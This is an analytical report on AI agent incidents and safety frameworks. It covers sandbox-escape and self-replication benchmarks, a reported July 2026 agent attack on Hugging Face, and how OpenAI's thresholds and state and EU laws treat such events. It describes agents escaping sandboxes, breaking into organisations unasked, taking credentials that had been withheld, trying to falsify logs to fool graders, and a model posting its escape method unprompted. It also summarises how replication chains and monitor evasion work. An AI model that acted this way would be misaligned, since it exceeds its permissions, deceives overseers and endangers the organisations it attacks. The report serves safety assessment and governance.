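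To judge a result, outsiders need the score under each way of counting, the number of runs on each task that involved cheating, and the exact rules the model received. They also need to know how the testers looked for cheating and how much their method tends to miss. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the share of unearned passes next to every score. Shao and colleagues would add the resources that the agent could and couldn't see, the retained records of its runs and, where possible, a measurement of how much cheating inflated the score.

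METR's summary for Sol defines cheating and gives three estimates, but it gives no cheating rate or breakdown by task, so readers can't tell how many runs account for the difference between 11 hours and 270 hours. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of that review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

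## How far the evidence carries to sandbox escape, security bypass and autonomous replication

Judging how dangerous an agent is means comparing the barrier it got past with what a particular threat would require. An agent may escape a sandbox by finding one flaw. Breaking into a well-run company requires several skills in succession, and replicating across the internet requires those skills plus others unrelated to passing a test.

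Skills transfer between goals, so an agent that finds an unknown flaw while looking for a test answer could use the same skill to steal data. But when every step of a plan is necessary, the agent's chance of finishing can't be higher than its chance of completing the hardest step. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 2% of the time at the fifth. If the steps are independent, it will complete the plan in about 1.3% of attempts (0.9⁴ × 0.02). Someone who had watched only the first four steps might estimate 66%.

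### Sandbox escape

To escape a sandbox, an agent has to explore its surroundings, recognise a weakness and use it. It also needs a connection to other machines to do anything outside. It doesn't need money, and it needs stealth only if someone is watching.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from UK AISI, describes a planned test of this ability called SandboxEscapeBench. The sandboxes are containers, which separate a program from the rest of a machine but share the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole separate computer and is generally a stronger barrier. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine and left a flag in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that got the flag had escaped from the container, but the virtual machine still confined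 it.

The benchmark has 18 public tasks. In each one the researchers introduced a weakness already known to security specialists and wrote a working solution to prove the task was possible. They told the agent that it was in a container and had to get out, but not what the weakness was. Nobody monitored the agent or tried to stop it. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes at grade 1 to an hour or two at grade 5. Two other experts largely agreed with the grades.

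GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, escaped in 40% of their runs at grade 3, where an agent needs specific knowledge or must combine several steps. Neither escaped at grade 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 49% implies that it succeeded in nearly every run on the six easiest tasks, which reproduce common configuration mistakes. Many runs cost about a dollar. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of runs overall.

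GPT-5.2 scored 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and nearly half of all its runs contained language that resembled a refusal. Part of the drop may therefore reflect reluctance to escape, even though the test asked it to.

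These results went out of date within weeks. In March 2026, UK AISI's summary *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Marchand and colleagues found that it solved every task at least once in five attempts. The model had 40 times the earlier token budget, so some of the improvement probably came from extra computing. Only 14 of its runs failed, all because the sandbox crashed. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's run.

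A model that solves every task in the benchmark can't necessarily escape every sandbox, because the benchmark contains only known flaws, most of which a careful operator would have fixed, and excludes escapes from virtual machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, recommends virtual machine isolation as a bare minimum. A sandbox can also fail without the agent leaving it. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

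During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models escaped the container in four ways the researchers had not intended. Two relied on publicly documented default credentials that nobody had changed, and two on known flaws that the tasks were not meant to test. The researchers then closed these routes. All four escapes were genuine, but counting them would have credited the models with skills they had not used.

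The July 2026 incident covers part of what the benchmark leaves out, since OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw and nobody had asked them to escape.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes an earlier case that falls between a planned test and an unplanned demonstration. A simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox and told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. The sandbox was supposed to connect only to a few chosen services. The model gained broad internet access using a method Anthropic calls "moderately sophisticated" and emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

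The escape is good evidence of ability, because Anthropic had put the restriction there on purpose and the model got past it. It is no evidence that the model would have tried to leave unprompted. The posts are weak evidence of ability, because publishing text online took little skill once the model had internet access, but they are good evidence of what the model will do unprompted, because it decided to publish them itself. Anthropic describes the posts as an effort to demonstrate success.

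Even after this escape, the model depended on Anthropic. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic points out that the model did not show it could reach any internal systems or its own weights, which it would need to operate independently.

Anthropic's automated audits had not shown how severe this kind of behaviour could be, because they cannot easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers. The company saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In several cases, the model obtained credentials and other resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Mythos Preview had seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6 in tests that measured only its decisions. Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater abilities and the wider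 uses they allow.

### Security bypass

A security bypass usually takes more steps than a sandbox escape. The agent has to choose a target, find a way in, extend its access and achieve its goal before defenders remove it.

Some ways of getting into a system are much harder than others. An agent that logs in with a password someone left in public has not defeated the login system, which is designed to accept any valid password. Using an exposed password takes far less skill than finding a new flaw in a defence that its owners maintain.

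The agents that attacked Hugging Face used both leaked credentials and new software flaws. The distinction matters for predicting what an agent could do to its next target. Leaked credentials are no help against a company that has leaked nothing, but an agent that can find new flaws in one company's software can probably find them in another's.

Many planned tests do part of this work for the agent. ExploitGym supplies the flaw, and SandboxEscapeBench guarantees that one exists. Marchand and colleagues measured how much this help matters by telling two models which weakness each task contained. Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled. The hint helped GPT-5 when its token budget was small but barely helped when the budget was large. A test that names the flaw may therefore overstate what one model could do unaided but be about right for another.

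Tests on simulated corporate networks come closer to a complete attack. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's simulated networks. The institute also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, but calls them inexact predictors because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard.

A defender who notices an attack and responds is harder to simulate, and agents may be weakest against this kind of opponent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the group's *Frontier Risk Report*, describes agents that could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. The same agents did significantly worse when a task called for strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. These findings come from February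 and March 2026, and newer models may do better.

Unplanned incidents provide some evidence that the tests don't, because some of the agents chose their own targets and the security they faced was real. The incidents are weaker evidence of how agents would perform against alert defenders. Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins.

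Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 performs at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests, so weaker skills don't explain the newer model's better behaviour in the company's simulated exercise. But not every new model behaves better. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software they install.

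### Autonomous replication

An agent looking for a test answer has no reason to copy its own weights, since the copy would not know the answer either. It also has no reason to secure servers that will outlast the test, earn money to pay for them, or prepare for someone trying to remove it. So an incident in which an agent breaks into other people's computers may provide no evidence about whether it can do any of these things. In July, OpenAI's agents had access to Hugging Face's servers, but many of the agents still stopped running.

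UK AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, was an early attempt to measure the abilities needed for autonomous replication one by one. It has 20 evaluations in four groups: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines while evading human control. UK AISI tested seven models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. That standard is lenient, because a model with an independent 7% chance of success on each attempt would meet it.

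The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind financial services use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get model weights past realistic defences. UK AISI used the benchmark mainly to rule replication out, because a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate, but one that can might still fail to put the parts together.

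Scores rose quickly on the 11 of the 20 evaluations that UK AISI tracked over time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were still weakest at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them. The tasks were simplified, and UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would try to replicate unprompted.

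In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested several of these steps in sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), they told agents to break into a server, install a language model there and get it running. Some agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these agents copied their own models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. The results for three generations of Claude, excluding runs in which the model refused, were as follows.

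| Model | Released | Took full control of the server | Got a working model running on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 of 36 runs | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |

All three took over the server almost every time, so a tester who saw only the break-ins would have rated them about equal. They differed in the steps that followed. A break-in by Opus 4 would have been very weak evidence that it could replicate. This reassurance may not last long, since the success rate in the table rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

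OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs and completed the task in 33% of the rest. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that can run on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33% while copying its own weights. In one demonstration it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next attack without human help.

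Air and colleagues removed several difficulties that a real replicator would face. They named the target, gave each server a single simple flaw and no layers of defence, and provided chips powerful enough to run the model. They also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They did not test whether agents could find suitable servers on the internet, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication in practice. The agents also didn't have to earn money, pass an identity check or survive an attempt to remove them.

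A longer chain of copies is harder to complete. In the laboratory version of the experiment, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of its runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If the model got only one attempt at each, its chance of succeeding against all three would be about one in a thousand.

But a real replicator could try again after a failure, so the weakest step would not necessarily stop it. It would spread if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before someone removed it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself, and at 81% it would need little more than one. How many attempts it could make would depend on how many suitable servers it found and how soon defenders noticed. Air and colleagues write that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect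 an intrusion. The ten-day figure comes from a 2024 survey, and Hugging Face reacted much faster.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* considers a nearer threat, a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". If this happened inside an AI company, the agents could use the company's own models and computers. They would not need to steal weights, find servers elsewhere or earn money, which are the hardest steps of replication.

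METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, a collection of real incidents and information about how the companies deploy their agents. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

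One of METR's researchers also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they need to reason in writing to solve hard problems and monitors can read that reasoning.

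The July incident, two months after METR published these conclusions, is consistent with them. The agents cooperated and attacked without permission, but OpenAI had started them itself, so this was not a rogue deployment in the full sense. Because nobody was actively investigating the agents at the time, their success doesn't show that they could have survived a determined search.

Motive matters more for replication than for a single break-in, because replication would take sustained effort that contributes nothing to the assigned task. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

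### Comparing the three inferences

Incidents in which agents get around the limits of their tests are the strongest evidence of dangerous capability in the case of sandbox escape, because what the agent did is almost the same as the threat. The evidence gets weaker as the threat requires more steps that the agent never attempted.

| Threat | What incidents have shown | What remains untested | Strength of the inference |
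|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | Agents left a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw | How often they would succeed against other well-maintained sandboxes | Strong for the ability, but not for its reliability |
| Security bypass | Agents chose targets and broke into real organisations | Success against alert defenders with no leaked credentials to exploit | Partial: stronger for poorly defended targets |
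| Autonomous replication | Agents ran commands on other people's computers | Copying their own weights, paying for lasting computing power and surviving removal | Weak |

The last row applies to an agent acting alone. A person who wanted to release a replicating agent could supply the money, the first servers and a list of targets. The Palisade experiment is more relevant to that case, since its researchers provided much the same help.

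A developer could test sandbox escape directly by asking a model to break out of the exact sandbox in use, after specialists have updated and checked that sandbox. Anthropic has asked its outside testers to do something similar. One success would prove that the model can escape, but failures would be less conclusive. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and more computing power might raise that rate.

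A good test of security bypass would need a realistic company network, kept up to date and defended by skilled staff who don't know when the attack will begin. The testers would tell the agent what to obtain but not which flaw to use. They could leave stray credentials in some versions of the network and remove them from others, to see how much the agent depends on them.

For replication, the test would have to include the whole sequence, with simulated payments and identity checks, and defenders who remove the copies they find. Testers would run it for weeks and track whether the number of copies grew or fell. In its RepliBench article, UK AISI said that end-to-end tests in realistic security environments are a direction for future research, but are difficult to build because real systems are complex. Before running the test, testers would also have to be sure that no copy could leave the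 test network, so they would need reliable evidence about whether the agent can escape a sandbox.

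## How safety frameworks and laws treat unplanned demonstrations

Tests this thorough take a long time to build, but a developer whose model has just broken out of a sandbox has to decide quickly whether to treat it as more dangerous. The rules for that decision come mainly from frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they will respond to dangerous abilities. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's frameworks allow the company to raise a model's rating after an incident, but neither they nor the main laws on frontier AI require a developer to do so. The EU's code of practice can require a developer to reassess the risk.

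### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. The cybersecurity thresholds are as follows.

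| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Security controls, protection against misuse before release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use |
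| Critical | Find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate at this level |

OpenAI normally rates a model before releasing it. It runs automated tests with preset scores that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, receives the results and anything noteworthy that affects how to interpret them. The group can ask for deeper study or recommend safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

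The rating is supposed to reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's only example of such evidence is how sound the tests' methods are, but the phrase is broad enough to include an unplanned attack. So an incident may change a rating, but the rules don't require the group to reopen a rating after an incident.

Some models may never get a rating, because the framework covers only models that OpenAI plans to release and internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The prototype behind most of the July attack was never meant for release, so it could easily have fallen outside the framework until it broke into another company.

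The rules are firmer about safeguards. OpenAI promises to review them if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, and an agent's escape from its sandbox is evidence of that. It also promises to start work on stronger safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before making a formal decision.

OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for autonomous replication. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category, Model Autonomy, to a list of "Research Categories" because it thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. The only response the framework lists for replication is to make it a tracked category. Until OpenAI does that, even a complete demonstration would not change a rating, because none exists. The definition also excludes replication that relies on abilities OpenAI already tracks, so a model that spread by hacking, like the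 agents in Palisade Research's experiment, would presumably count as a cybersecurity risk instead.

Another research category, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. If a model has this ability and is already rated High in a tracked category, OpenAI has to report on its safeguards against misalignment, even if the model's rating hasn't changed. The framework already states that such a model could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk if it got past sandboxes or monitoring.

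Critics and OpenAI were already arguing about this duty months before the July attack. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that in February critics accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. After the July attack, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI would find it hard to repeat its earlier defence for the prototype, because its agents had just worked for days without human direction.

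### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second framework on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before the attack, to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is clearer about incidents in one respect. It lists investigations of serious incidents and critical safety incidents as sources for the company's risk assessments, alongside planned tests, outside research and monitoring after release. OpenAI therefore recognises these investigations as evidence about a model's risk, but it still doesn't commit to changing a rating because of one.

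The highest of its three tiers for hacking repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word and adds examples, including finding and using unknown flaws autonomously, running a self-directed campaign, adapting to strong defences, and sustaining an operation from start to finish without human intervention. These examples closely resemble what happened in July, although the strength of the defences is disputed.

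OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory. One example for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. This is closer to a threshold for autonomous replication than anything in the older document.

The newer framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk comes from getting around oversight. Neither its tiers nor its section on safeguards repeats the promise to halt development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy the model.

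### Whether the July attack met the Critical threshold

Several people outside OpenAI thought it did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Johnson agreed, based on what he called a plain reading. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but said it was conducting a thorough review.

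The part of the definition about unknown flaws is hard to apply because it requires working attacks "of all severity levels" on "many" critical systems. Epoch AI counted at least three unknown flaws that the agents used in two companies' systems, and it isn't clear that either company's systems were critical in the intended sense. Johnson conceded that the wording is disputable, because the threshold might require more severe flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

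The part about novel attacks fits much better. The agents planned and carried out a break-in from start to finish, and nobody had given them even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face. In its August technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The leaked credentials and the doubts about Hugging Face's defences are possible reasons against a Critical rating. Another is that the threshold may concern what one model can do, not a group of hundreds of agents, although OpenAI promises to test models with the best available scaffolds, which could reasonably include software for running many copies together.

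The evidence doesn't prove that the prototype was Critical, but it was strong enough that OpenAI could hardly have ruled that out. OpenAI said on 28 July that it would take the incident to the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework once its review was complete. According to the August report, the investigation and the repairs went through the group and a board committee. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rating for the prototype.

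A rating might have made little practical difference, because by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it, which was at least as strict as the halt a Critical rating would have required. The rating still matters for judging OpenAI's earlier actions. If the prototype was already Critical when the tests began, OpenAI had been developing it without the safeguards it had promised for such a model. Other developers would also have learned from a Critical rating that a model of ordinary size can reach the highest threshold.

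OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Sol at High. That is defensible if the model is judged only by its part in the attack, since the Sol agents mostly repeated what others had worked out or used credentials they had found.

### Astra's Critical rating

Six weeks after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave a different model a Critical rating, based mainly on planned tests. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, its next model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also stated that Astra had played no part in the attack.

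By 1 September OpenAI was no longer in doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on this test and used far fewer tokens. Experts then had it examine a browser and an operating system, both well defended. It found unknown flaws in both and used them to break out of the browser's own sandbox and gain full control of the operating system.

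These results included a small unplanned demonstration. The test with 20 recent flaws was meant to measure attacks on known flaws, but Astra also found and used two that nobody knew about. OpenAI published this as part of its evidence, so it evidently accepts that a model can reveal an ability the test was not designed to measure, at least when this happens inside the test.

To conclude that the prototype fell below the threshold, someone would also have to read the threshold more strictly than OpenAI seems to have read it for Astra. The expert assessments OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many" systems, and Irregular had found that Astra still solved none of its hardest challenges. OpenAI was probably right to be cautious, and the severity of the flaws makes the case that Astra met the threshold stronger in one respect. But the prototype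 had broken into a real company with working defences, and Astra's published tests did not show that Astra could do this.

Astra was reportedly not involved, but a model from the same family took part in the separate July incident inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI stresses that this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference is a good reason not to blame Astra for the other model's actions, but a weaker reason to ignore what the incident suggests about Astra's ability, because models in one family presumably share much of their earlier training. OpenAI did not mention the incident in its published case for the Critical rating.

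Astra received the higher rating even though it behaved better than Sol. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the July incident, and added opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to use these opportunities in 56% of tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra never did. A Critical rating depends on what a model can do, so neither good behaviour nor an incident that shows only bad behaviour should change it.

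OpenAI announced the Critical rating together with its judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had delayed parts of the work for several weeks, but because of the joint announcement, there was no announced period in which Astra was rated Critical and all development had stopped. A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, criticises the framework's condition for ending a halt, which is that OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The criticism of that clause is fair, since OpenAI both writes the standard and decides when it has met it. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a written plan alone would not satisfy it.

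### The promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August, after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for a broader approach that would build on the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing framework dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra under the 2025 framework.

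*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out OpenAI's early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. At the end of September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to release, with a section on responding to incidents and disclosing them. A new version of its Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December.

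### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The formal thresholds in the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic monitored models' hacking ability but set no threshold for it, so a model could break into a company without crossing a threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the policy required it to treat the model as over it. In May 2025 Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 and added safeguards against chemical and biological weapons before establishing that the model needed them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to rely more on regular risk reports.

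Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 includes a critical capability level for cyberattacks. It relies mainly on early-warning evaluations, which are planned tests meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level. Under both companies' 2025 policies, an incident could inform the company's judgement but would not by itself determine a rating. Both companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions are a better guide to their general approach than to their current obligations.

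### Harm and ability in the law

The law can require a developer to report an incident and sometimes to reassess the risk, but it does not set ratings. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

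Most types of incident that developers must report under SB 53 involve actual harm. They include deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing its weights. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known harm of either kind.

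One clause applies even if no one is hurt. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause excludes evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour, presumably so that developers can test for deception without having to report every positive result. This makes it a narrow rule about unplanned demonstrations.

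ExploitGym probably falls outside the exclusion, because its designers wanted to measure hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. Some of them tried to falsify records of their actions, but OpenAI reports that they were trying to fool the automatic graders and that there was little evidence they tried to thwart human reviewers. A grader that marks a test may not count as a control or a monitor. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors.

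The clause's deception requirement is an odd test of dangerous capability. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox subverts a control but does not necessarily deceive anyone, so a highly skilled agent could escape without triggering the clause. A much weaker agent that lied to a monitor might trigger it, if the lie also demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was better suited to cases like the July attack. It required developers to report a model acting on its own initiative or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, so the duty to report now depends mostly on harm in New York too. Developers there will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days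 in California.

The EU Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules on reporting serious incidents mostly concern harm, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, but they also cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. The code goes further than either American law by requiring a developer to update its risk assessment when it has reason to think that the old one no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss involving the model or a similar one. A developer may therefore have to update its assessment because of what an event reveals, even if the event caused no serious harm.

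This duty may not cover the most important model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the internal model that did most of the work in July. The AI Act mainly regulates models that developers have put on the market. Sol was on the market and took part, so the code seems to require at least a reassessment of Sol, though that could confirm its existing rating.

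| Document | Effect of an incident on the model's rating | Harm or ability |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | May change it | Ability |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | May change it; incident investigations are a listed source | Ability |
| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, 2025 | May inform it, where a threshold exists | Ability, mainly in planned tests |
| California's SB 53 | Need not change it, but the developer may have to report | Mostly harm, with one clause on deceiving the developer |
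| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Need not change it, but the developer may have to report | Mostly harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Need not change it, but may force a reassessment | Harm for most reports, risk revealed for reassessment |

SB 53 can also give a company's own promises legal force, because large developers have to follow the frameworks they publish under it. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, which includes the statement that incident investigations inform risk assessments. That statement therefore has more legal weight than OpenAI's promise to halt development, which is in the Preparedness Framework. Nolan describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

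### Acting when a developer cannot rule out danger

OpenAI had used the "cannot rule out" standard before Astra. In December 2025, it was already planning as though its new models could reach High. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It also says that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them does not prove that the model has reached it. By contrast, a successful attack can show that a model has an ability, but a year without incidents does not show that it lacks one.

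The case for acting on one incident is that precautions cost much less than the harm that could occur while a developer waits for a second incident to be sure. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million, and releasing a model over the threshold without them would cause an expected $10 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worth paying for whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's frameworks cover even larger harms.

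How much one incident should raise the estimated chance that a model is over the threshold depends on the barrier. Suppose testers initially put that chance at 10%. The model then gets through a properly working barrier, which they would expect from 50% of models over the threshold and 2% of models under it. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 74%, since 0.10 × 0.50 / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74. If the model had only used a connection that someone left open, the testers might expect that from 50% of models over the threshold and 40% of those under it. The chance would then rise only to about 12%.

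Even 12% would justify the safeguards in this example, which shows how demanding the standard can be. Testers who take the standard literally can never completely rule out a dangerous ability. The problem will grow as models reach the top of the tests, as Astra did on ExploitBench, because a test that every new model passes can't show that any of them is safe. A developer might then give every model the highest rating, which would no longer distinguish the most dangerous ones.

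False alarms can also delay development and disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It took these steps in response to both the July attack and Astra, so they can't all be attributed to Astra's rating. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks that don't appear directly related to security. When safeguards block defenders, they may leave other systems easier to attack.

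A strict rule could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its four cases by searching its own records. If every discovery automatically halted development, a company would have a strong reason to search less thoroughly. Reporting laws don't fully solve this, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. Investigators with independent access to the records would help more.

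Raising a model's capability rating temporarily would keep most of the benefit of raising it, while a false alarm would cause weeks of delay instead of lasting restrictions. When a model defeats a working barrier, the developer could immediately apply the safeguards for the next threshold, test the ability directly, and then confirm the rating or lift it. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, taking 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion, though planned tests had prompted its concern. When a model has only used an open connection, the developer could repair the test and investigate the behaviour without raising the rating.

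For the July prototype, this would have meant letting a few testers keep using the model under very tight control. OpenAI cut off access instead. That was safer at the time, but nobody can now test whether the model should have been rated Critical.

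## Where system cards and risk reports place these incidents

A developer that publishes an incident has to decide which part of its system card to put it in, and each part leads to different safeguards. Results on dangerous capabilities can put a model over a threshold, which may oblige the developer to add protections or stop development. Alignment results show how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and bad ones usually lead to further training or closer monitoring. Security findings lead to better sandboxes and stricter access. One break-in can be evidence on all three subjects, but OpenAI and Anthropic now describe such incidents mainly under alignment.

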